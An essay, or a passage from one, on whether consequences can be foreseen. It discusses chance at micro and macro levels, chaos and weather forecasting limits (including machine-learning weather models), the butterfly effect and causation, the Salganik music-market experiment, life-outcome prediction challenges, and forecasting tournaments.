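Using chances works only if each outcome has one chance, and the philosopher Leszek Wroński argues that many outcomes have more than one. He describes a gambler, John, who has promised his winnings to charity. The casino offers John one last throw of two dice, which a machine will roll when he presses a button. Two ones will double the money, and anything else will lose it all. John can instead stop now, which has a value of 1. Doubling the money has a value of only 1.5, because the second half would do less good than the first.

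Suppose that the world is deterministic and that, given the exact physical state of the machine, the dice will show two ones if John presses the button. The chance of two ones is then 1 at the microscopic level but, as List and Pivato would agree, 1/36 at the level of dice and throws.

| Result if John throws | Value | Chance at the micro level | Chance at the macro level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ones | 1.5 | 1 | 1/36 |
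| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 35/36 |
| Expected value | | 1.5 | about 0.04 |

Since stopping is worth 1, the micro-level chance implies that John should throw, and the macro-level chance implies that he should stop. Both are chances of the same event, so we can't resolve the conflict by assigning one to this throw and the other to throws in general. Two levels might also conflict in an indeterministic world. A police chief might find that crime is more likely at the railway station given the statistics for each neighbourhood, but more likely on a quiet street given the mental states and locations of everyone in the city that day.

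Wroński rejects the idea that John's question has no answer, because most choices could be described at two levels and objective consequentialism would then rarely determine which act is right. John also can't be obliged both to throw and to stop, since he can't do both. The Principal Principle doesn't answer the question either, because it specifies what he should believe given the micro-level chance and what he should believe given the macro-level chance, but not what he should believe if he knows both.

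Wroński himself uses the macro-level chance. We blame people for what they cause, and we describe those causes at the level of human action. For example, we blame a shooter for pulling the trigger, not for putting the gun's particles into one exact state, which he could not control. Because this answer appeals to blame as well as to the value of outcomes, the theory is no longer purely consequentialist. Wroński thinks that anyone who finds this unacceptable should give up objective consequentialism.

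Always using the macro-level chance also causes a problem. Suppose a reliable engineer scans the machine and tells John that the next throw will be two ones. John should surely press the button, although the macro-level chance is still 1/36. Clumsiness doesn't justify ignoring the scan, because the machine's state is already fixed and he only has to press a button. Subjective consequentialism gives a better answer, which is that John should stop while his credence in two ones is 1/36 and throw once he has good reason to trust the engineer.

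### Regretting a bet

Hare's wheel also raises a question about what "ought" means when it doesn't depend on the agent's evidence. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, distinguishes what an all-knowing, rational well-wisher would want someone to do from what there is most reason for her to do. The two usually agree. If a respectable doctor unknowingly gives a patient poisonous pills, an all-knowing well-wisher would want the patient to throw them away, and there is also most reason for her to do so, because they would poison her however she swallowed them.

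The wheel shows one way in which what an informed well-wisher would want someone to do could differ from what she has most reason to do. Suppose a woman can spin it to win $10 on red or lose $12 on black. She spins and gets red. A well-wisher who knew this would happen would have wanted her to spin. But spinning was a bad bet, and she couldn't choose to spin in a way that gave red, so she arguably had most reason not to spin. If she hadn't spun, there would have been no fact that she would have won if she had, and even an all-knowing well-wisher would have been content for her to keep her money.

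It is odd for the right choice to depend in this way on which choice she makes. Roth (2026) discusses a similar objection in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, where someone will toss a coin only if a bettor accepts a bet. She accepts and loses, and in hindsight it seems she should have refused. But if she had refused, nobody would have tossed the coin, and it would no longer be clear that she should have refused, even though refusing shouldn't remove an obligation to refuse.

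Roth replies that if a bettor who accepted and lost had refused instead, it would still have been true that she would have lost by accepting, since the coin did land against her. He supports this with a version in which a friend could have vetoed the bet. After the loss, it is clearly true that the friend could have prevented it. This seems to require that, if the friend had vetoed the bet, it would have been true that she would have lost without the veto. The reply may explain why people who lose a bet can say they should have refused it, but it doesn't help Ruth, because no coin was tossed in her case.

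Khoo (2021), in *No fact of the middle*, uses regret to argue against hidden facts about what would have happened. If there were such facts, we wouldn't know them, so we wouldn't know whether regret was appropriate, but in some cases we clearly do. Khoo grants that it still seems possible, for all anyone knows, that an untossed coin would have landed heads, and argues that this is compatible with there being no such facts. Someone who believes in these facts could reply that regret should depend on the chances instead of the hidden result. On either view, Ruth can regret turning down a bet worth $50 on average, but she can't be sure that she missed $200, as she could be if her friend had tossed the coin anyway and it had landed heads.

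## The weather: how far ahead a physical system can be foreseen

Ruth's coin would have landed a second or two after the toss. Meteorologists have to follow small differences for days or weeks, and nobody knows exactly how far ahead they could forecast even with the best possible data.

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the difficulty by accident shortly before a conference in 1960. Lorenz recalled in *The Essence of Chaos* (2005) that he was testing a popular method of statistical forecasting and needed artificial weather that never repeated itself. He produced it with twelve equations on a desk-sized computer that took about a minute to simulate a day.

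Edward Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of a weather simulation, so he stopped the computer and restarted it with a line of numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later it had simulated about two months, and the new results were nothing like the old ones. The computer printed only three decimal places, so he had restarted it with rounded numbers. The two runs agreed at first, but then the difference between them doubled about every four days.

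Accounts of the episode differ on the digits. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* gives 0.506127 rounded to 0.506, while Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives 0.785329 rounded to 0.785. Rounding to three places changes a number by at most 0.0005. An error of that size, doubling every four days, grows to about 1 after eleven doublings, or 44 days, which fits Lorenz's memory that all resemblance had gone by some point in the second month.

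Nothing in the program was random, so entering the full digits would have reproduced the first run exactly. Lorenz had found sensitive dependence, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

### When the error doubles at every step

Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and any error in measuring it doubles at each step. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2ⁿ after n steps, so it fills the whole range after

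n = log₂(1/e₀)

steps. With an error of one part in a million, this takes about 20 steps. With an instrument a thousand times better, it takes about 30. The thousandfold improvement buys only ten more steps, and the next thousandfold improvement would buy another ten.

Each step of List and Pivato's doubling rule doubles the gap between two nearby numbers until the gap becomes large. To foresee a hundred steps, an observer would have to know the starting number to about one part in 10³⁰. That precision is unattainable in practice, but in principle a precise enough measurement could extend the forecast to any number of steps.

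### A horizon that better data cannot move

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that observation could never distinguish certain deterministic fluids from indeterministic ones. These fluids, like the atmosphere, contain motions of many sizes, from continental winds down to gusts. In a later talk, *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) estimated that small errors in the large-scale pattern double in about three days, but that errors in fine details, like the positions of single clouds, double in hours or less. The errors in the details then disturb the larger pattern. Halving the errors in the details would therefore extend the forecast by a few hours at most.

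A scaling argument in ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains why the total time can be finite. Let k be the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a given distance, and suppose that the energy of the motion falls off as k⁻ᵖ. The time an error needs to climb from one scale to the scale twice as large is then proportional to

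k^(−(3 − p)/2)

In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, p is 5/3, so each step up in scale takes 0.63 times as long as the next one. Suppose the last step, to the largest scale, takes 4 days. The steps before it take 2.5 days, 1.6 days, 1 day and so on, and the total is only 10.8 days even if the series is infinite. The six largest steps account for 10.1 days. Someone who observes everything down to that level could therefore extend the forecast by at most 16 hours by measuring every smaller swirl of air perfectly.

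If p is 3 or more, the small steps take at least as long as the large ones, and the total time has no limit. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a p of 5/3 at the scale of whole weather systems. The measured p at that scale is closer to 3, and it drops to 5/3 only below about 400 km. This seems to affect how long the horizon is more than whether there is one, because only about seven doublings separate 400 km from the circumference of the Earth, and the times for all the smaller steps still have a finite sum.

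Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure for how far ahead weather can be predicted to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The figure is based on errors doubling every five days, a rate that Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) attribute to the Mintz-Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The growth rate alone sets no fixed limit, because halving the initial error would extend the forecast by five days. With Lorenz's doubling time of three days, the same sevenfold growth would take a little over eight days.

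Detailed simulations give better support for a limit of roughly two weeks. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe five runs of a physics-based model with a grid fine enough to represent thunderstorms. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather data. Within 12 hours, the variance in wind between the runs grew about 100,000-fold, mainly where it was raining. In simulations of this kind, tiny errors scramble the clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards through waves in the air, and reach even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

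This process matters little to today's forecasts. Selz and Craig report that it would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also found that errors at large scales may often limit forecasts of regional weather. Better measurements of the large-scale pattern can therefore still extend forecasts, even if there is a fixed limit to how far ahead they can reach.

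Nobody has measured that horizon in the atmosphere itself. As Lorenz pointed out in 1972, if we disturb the real atmosphere, we never find out what it would have done undisturbed.

### Fifty forecasts instead of one

In an ensemble forecast, forecasters run a simulation many times, starting each run from a slightly different state that fits the observations and often varying uncertain parts of the model too. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 such runs. If it rains in London on Saturday in 35 of them, the simplest estimate of the probability of rain is 35/50, or 70%.

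This number can be used directly in the expected-value formula. Suppose hiring a tent for a wedding costs £100, and rain without a tent would cost £400. The couple should hire the tent if the probability of rain is above 25%. If it rains in 15 of the 50 runs, or 30%, they should hire it, even though a single forecast of the most likely weather would be for a dry day.

The share of rainy runs is only as good as the model. If every run has the same flaw, all 50 can be wrong together, just as a hundred bets on one coin toss can all lose together. Forecasters therefore compare their probabilities with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

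(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If it really does rain on 70% of such days, the average is 0.21. Forecasting 100% on the same days would score 0.30, and 50% would score 0.25, so a forecaster does best by giving the true frequency.

Forecasts also score better when they separate wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is right about the frequency but scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, scores 0.09.

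For amounts of rain, forecasters use a related measure called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble with members xᵢ and an observed amount y, it is

CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second mean covers all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Suppose a storm will bring a town either 10 mm of rain or none. An ensemble of two runs, one with 10 mm and one with none, scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever happens. Two runs that both predict the average of 5 mm score 5. The average is a poor forecast here because it describes weather that will not occur. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that training learned models on CRPS helps to prevent such blurred forecasts.

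As the runs drift apart, the share of them showing a given kind of weather approaches its usual frequency for the place and season. Once 50 runs for a day in July show rain as often as it fell in past Julys, the ensemble adds nothing to the historical record.

### How far forecasts reach now

One standard test of a forecast is to correlate its departures from normal weather with the actual departures. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and many meteorologists treat 0.6 as the limit of practical usefulness. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports a 2019 study led by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang, which found that daily forecasts for the mid-latitudes were reliable for nine or ten days and might gain another four or five over the coming decades. Vonich and Hakim list several estimates of how much further forecasts might go:

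| Type of estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mid-latitudes, with starting errors cut to a tenth | About 15 days |
| Nearly identical simulations, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| Nearly identical simulations, tropics | More than 20 days |
| Ensembles, which average out random errors | About 23 days |

The estimates measure different things. Nearly identical simulations show how long one run of a model can predict another run of the same model, so they leave out errors in the model itself. Ensemble forecasts stay useful for longer partly because they predict less detail. Lorenz suggested in 1972 that a week's average temperature or total rainfall might be predictable even when the weather on each day was not.

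Many of the best forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which learn from about forty years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. According to Chen and colleagues, such models have outperformed the leading physics-based ones for up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Large ensembles therefore take little computing time.

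Chen and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from four learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Over distances of 4,000 km or more, the differences between the learned models' runs grew much as they did in ECMWF's. At around 400 km, the runs of one learned model, NeuralGCM, started out far too similar and diverged too slowly. The comparison covers only five days from a single starting date in June 2021, so it provides little evidence about other seasons and does not directly test a two-week limit.

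### Learned models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig ran the same test on six learned models as on their physics-based one, with starting differences a thousandth of the usual size. In some, including Pangu-Weather, the differences did not grow quickly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise scattered across the map instead of following the rain. In two models the fast growth disappeared when the researchers switched from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor. The lack of fast growth may be a property of the models only, even though it seems to imply that weather is predictable without limit.

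Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the models lack this growth because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simple system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed fast error growth similar to the Lorenz system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

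They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version had something like a butterfly effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. Part of that shortfall may simply be because the 1-hour version makes 24 predictions for every one the 24-hour version makes, and so has more chances to go wrong.

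A further experiment supports their explanation. They trained a network to predict past weather from present weather, and its predictions were useful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards for a matching network. Predicting backwards with physical equations should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time runs forwards, so small errors grow rapidly when the equations run backwards. The networks therefore seem to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that includes the average effect of small motions on large ones but not the errors those small motions produce. This helps to explain why the networks forecast so well, but it does not show that the real atmosphere can be predicted without limit.

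### A starting state chosen with hindsight

An experiment by Vonich and Hakim seems to challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to run forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and all 732 forecasts improved a great deal.

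For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of later weather. These runs stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and did measurably better than the unadjusted runs for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in weather data, so the adjusted starting conditions were not obviously less realistic than the originals.

These were not forecasts, because choosing each start required knowing the weather that followed. Sensitive dependence makes finding such a start easier, since small changes at the start can greatly alter a run. List and Pivato's rule is an extreme example. For any record of twenty real coin tosses, with heads written as A and tails as B, some starting number makes the rule reproduce the record exactly, though this does not make coin tosses predictable.

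The weather result means more than the example of the twenty tosses, where the starting number has to contain all twenty results. Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match, so GraphCast must have learned a good deal about how weather develops. However, successive weather maps resemble each other, which makes the match easier than the percentage suggests.

They also gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. The adjustments cut its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments therefore probably corrected real mistakes in the weather data, while others made up for GraphCast's own faults.

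Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the atmosphere could be predictable for a month or more. The physics-based simulations suggest a much stronger effect. The GraphCast results can't show which is right, because the version they used has a grid too coarse for thunderstorms. The real weather of 2020 did include thunderstorms, but the starting states were fitted to the weather that followed, so the adjustments may already allow for the storms' effects. Lorenz said in 1972 that any method that generally gave good daily forecasts two weeks or more ahead would prove conclusively that such forecasts are possible. Vonich and Hakim have shown that suitable starting states exist for GraphCast, but not how anyone could find them in time to make a forecast.

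### The butterfly and the tornado

In the title of a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, partly because he was not sure that such a small disturbance could cross the equator. But he added that if a flap could set off a tornado, it could equally prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances change the order in which weather events occur but not how often they occur.

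An event can depend on a butterfly's flap even if the flap leaves the event's probability unchanged. A comment on the forum post *Does butterfly affect?* suggests a simple example, which is whether the sum of a long list of whole numbers is odd or even. Changing any one number from odd to even would change the answer. Suppose that a hundred people each write down a number, and that each is equally likely to choose an odd or an even one. One of them, Ana, writes 7, and the total is even. If she had written 8, the total would have been odd, but the probability of an even total was 1/2 whichever she wrote.

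The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that butterflies and tornadoes are related in a similar way. His argument uses a property of chaotic systems called mixing, which the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs illustrated with a drop of ink in a glass of water. Stirring stretches the drop into finer and finer threads until every spoonful contains about the same amount of ink. By then the colour of a spoonful no longer shows where the drop went in.

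The glass stands for all the possible states of the weather, and the drop for all the states that fit some description, such as "the butterfly flaps". Each exact state has only one future. But the futures of all the states in the drop spread out until the share of them with a tornado equals the tornado's ordinary frequency. For any two events A and B, described in the usual coarse way,

lim (t→∞) P(B at time t | A at time 0) = P(B)

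The doubling rule mixes in the same way. If we divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into 1,024 equal intervals, ten steps stretch each one over the whole range, so knowing which interval a number started in no longer helps predict the next letter.

Suppose a Texas county has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tornado in any given hour. A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and months later a tornado strikes the county. If the butterfly had kept still and everything else had been the same at that moment, the weather months later would have been like a fresh draw from the usual possibilities, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tornado in that county and hour. So without the flap, there would almost certainly have been no tornado then. But beforehand, a tornado in that hour was equally likely whether the butterfly flapped or kept still.

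Park contrasts this with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. His sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but only because nothing about it could stop the tornado. Countless exact movements of the butterfly's wings could have stopped it, but these are spread evenly among flaps and non-flaps.

Philosophers who define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects must deny that the flap caused the tornado, but many who define causes by what would have happened without them can say that it did. Park concludes that the question has no definite answer in the ordinary sense of "cause", because the word normally covers both relations and one rarely occurs without the other.

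Park's claim about what would have happened depends on accepting a counterfactual when its outcome is overwhelmingly likely. On Lewis's stricter standard, it is false that the tornado would not have occurred, because there was still a small chance of one. He also assumes that the weather is deterministic and at least approximately mixing. The formula is exact only in the limit, though the probabilities can become practically equal much sooner.

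### Choosing only whether to flap

Imagine that the butterfly is an agent who wants to prevent tornadoes. It can choose to flap or keep still, but it can't choose one exact flap from the many that fit the description. If a tornado would do a million units of harm, flapping has an expected harm from that tornado of

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

and so does keeping still. The tornado therefore gives it no reason to prefer either, and it should decide by the nearer effects, such as whether flapping takes it to a flower. This remains true if the tornado happens and the butterfly learns that keeping still would almost certainly have prevented it. Had it kept still and a tornado struck anyway, it could have said the same about flapping.

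More control over its wings would not help a butterfly unless it could also predict the result of each exact movement, which would require knowing the rest of the atmosphere almost perfectly. The butterfly faces Hájek's problem of clumsiness and is also ignorant of what each movement would cause.

Some acts can still affect the distant future of a system that mixes. Park's formula assumes that the long-run frequencies stay fixed, but adding enough greenhouse gas to the air changes the conditions that determine them. This can make heatwaves more common decades later, though nobody could predict the days on which they will come. The formula also applies only to systems that mix, and it is much less clear whether human affairs do. That uncertainty matters both for predicting people's choices and for the moral problem of the bandit who spared an ancestor of Hitler.

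## One music market run in eight parallel copies: how predictable people are

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, came close to rerunning a small market for songs. They built a website offering 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. Visitors, mostly young people in the United States, could listen to any song, had to rate each one they played from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. Over two experiments, 14,341 people took part.

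In each experiment, the website assigned a fifth of the visitors at random to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads, and the visitors didn't know that other worlds existed.

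The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the current number one in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second. For a song in the middle of the second experiment's list, the chance was about 5%. Of two equally good songs, the one that happened to get a few early downloads would therefore get many more listeners, and so more downloads.

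### Unequal and unpredictable success

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all the downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. If mᵢ is the share of song i and there are S songs, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

This is 0 if all the songs have equal shares and close to 1 if a single song gets every download.

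| | No download counts | Eight worlds with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was more unequal in every world with counts than in the group without them, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share between each pair of worlds. A song with shares of 2%, 4% and 6% in three worlds would score (2 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 percentage points. Some difference is unavoidable, because two groups of 700 people never have quite the same tastes. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the 1,400 or so people who saw no counts into halves, a thousand times, and compared the halves. The worlds with counts differed more than the halves did. The differences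 between worlds were also about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, though the statistical evidence for that increase was borderline.

Watts gave an example in a 2007 article for the *New York Times Magazine*. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who saw no download counts, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another.

Taste still mattered. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Suppose a record executive had to predict every song's share in a world from the second experiment. If she guessed 1/48 for each, her errors would add up to 0.77 on average. If she knew exactly how popular each song was among people who saw no counts, her errors would still add up to 0.65, only 16% less.

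### How close this comes to rerunning history

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have been lucky. Sales figures can't settle the question, because they come from only one history. Salganik and Watts point out that settling it would require going back to the day of publication and letting events run again several times. Their experiment does the equivalent for 48 songs in eight parallel worlds, which makes it a rare direct test of how much success depends on luck.

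Although single songs rose and fell, their average ranks across the eight worlds were stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between the first two experiments. Sorting the list made success much more unequal but hardly changed which songs did well on average. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international visitors, inequality was about the same as in the second, but the correlation between the average ranks fell to 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. So the market had not mixed in Park's sense, because a song's appeal still affected its chances after hundreds of people had made their choices.

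However, each world had different visitors, who arrived in a different order, so the worlds were not exact reruns. Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove the unpredictability. This is true of knowing what kinds of people use the site, but the experiment can't show that someone who knew each visitor's tastes and the exact order of arrival would also have failed to predict the outcome. The unpredictability may depend on the level of description, as with List and Pivato's doubling rule.

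It was also a simple market, with no radio, advertising or critics, and visitors could not discuss the songs with friends. The researchers suspect that social influence is stronger in real markets, which would make hits there even less predictable. That seems likely, but real audiences also have more time to find good songs that started badly. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later paper by Salganik and Watts, reports an experiment in which they reversed the displayed popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the favourite. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

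### 160 teams try to predict six outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to predict how people's lives turn out, called the Fragile Families Challenge. Much more is known in advance about a person's life than about a hit song. The competition used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families five times between the child's birth and ninth birthday, and had also tested the children and visited their homes. The competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

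Their task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half the families for teams to train their models on, and kept back the rest to test the predictions. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

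The organisers scored the entries with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average among the training families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

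Because R² uses squared errors, even 0.2 is a smaller improvement than it sounds. If predicting the average grade for every child is typically wrong by 0.70 points on a four-point scale, a model with an R² of 0.2 is typically wrong by

√0.8 × 0.70 ≈ 0.63 points.

The best entries also did only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. In an interview with Lauren Maffeo and Cynthia Rudin, Salganik recalled being very surprised by this. He doubted that any "magical 13,001st variable" would have made a huge difference.

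A model of a rare event can be useful even if its R² is low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the training families had been evicted, compared with 21% who had lost a job, which makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose a model gives a tenth of families a 22% risk of eviction and the rest a risk of about 4%, and both estimates are correct. Its R² is only about 0.05, but the first group is about five times as likely to be evicted. If preventing an eviction were worth ten times the cost of helping a family with its rent, and the help always worked, a city should help families with a risk above 10%. The city could use this model to choose those families.

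The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the typical outcome, the chosen model scored only 0.01 higher than a model with a single variable. Height was an exception, with an R² of 0.62, but a model using only the child's sex and height at age nine did just as well. Measures that combined several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers.

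### Noise, and mistakes in learning

In a news report by Princeton SPIA (2020), Sara McLanahan, who had led the original study for two decades, said the Challenge's results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories leave out some important variables.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error differently. If X is everything the data contain about a child, Y is the child's grade and f(X) is the model's prediction, then

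E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data. The second is learning error, which arises when the model's prediction differs from the average for such children. Suppose two children have identical records, but one gets a grade of 2.0 and the other 3.4. The best possible prediction for both is 2.7, which has an average squared error of 0.49. A model that predicts 3.0 adds a learning error of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.58.

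Irreducible error depends on which facts the data include, so it is not the same as chance. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl's father had died after the data used for the predictions were collected. A boy with a predicted grade of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games instead. Another girl did better than predicted, and when she was small an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. The survey could have included a question about the neighbour's help, but the father's death came too late to be recorded.

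The interviewers looked for explanations after the grades were known, so these stories have the same weakness as weather forecasts that start from a state chosen with hindsight. Other children may have lost a parent without their grades falling. The interviews also can't show how much each source contributes to the total error.

Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions can reduce irreducible error, but the model then has more to learn from the same number of families. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

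Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, come closer to measuring the part played by chance. In their competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They scored the entries with F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who did have a child (P) with the share of actual parents whom the model found (R):

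F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model that used a detailed survey had a P of 91% and an R of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best that used government records covering about six million people scored 0.59. A language model trained on life histories scored 0.57. A simple model that used only people's own stated plans to have children scored 0.64, better than any of the models that had the government records but not those plans. (The scores are not strictly comparable, because more people in the survey had children.)

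They then simulated a population in which everyone had a fixed intention about having a child, and chance affected only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model given everyone's intentions, ages and partners could score only 0.86 to 0.94 on a survey like the real one, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. So chance in reproduction explains only part of the shortfall. The true limit might be higher, because some of what they treated as chance may depend on genes that a test could identify, or lower, because they left out chance in meeting partners, keeping jobs and staying healthy.

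### Forecasting tournaments

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. As a group, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

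People did better in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, in which most questions closed within a year. Tetlock's team selected the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. This large gain in skill extends the range of useful forecasts by months, but someone who chooses by consequences may care about effects that last for decades.

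Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but someone deciding what to do needs to know what would change if she acted. Researchers have tested how well people forecast the effects of actions by asking them to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The academics had an advantage, however, because they already knew the results for three similar incentives.

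The result was less encouraging in a more realistic test, in which Katy Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes measurably increased visits during the four weeks they ran, but outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

### Why small causes can't all have large effects

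In *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives a reason to distrust many studies that report large effects on behaviour from small influences, such as reading words about old age, adopting a confident posture or seeing the local football team lose. Everyone meets many such influences every day. If they all had large effects, they would interfere with one another like piranhas in one tank, making it hard to see a consistent effect of any of them.

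In the simplest case, the influences are independent and their effects add up. An influence that is present half the time and shifts behaviour by d standard deviations then accounts for d²/4 of the total variance. These shares can't total more than 1, so at most four such influences can each shift behaviour by a full standard deviation. If there are a hundred equal ones, each can shift it by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

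One reader objected that thousands of causes, such as cyanide and car crashes, have huge and predictable effects on mortality. Gelman replied that these causes are rare and act immediately, so they seldom coincide. The same arithmetic supports this reply. An influence that shifts the outcome by d standard deviations for one person in 10,000 accounts for only about d²/10,000 of the variance, so a hundred such influences could each shift it by ten standard deviations without exceeding the total variance.

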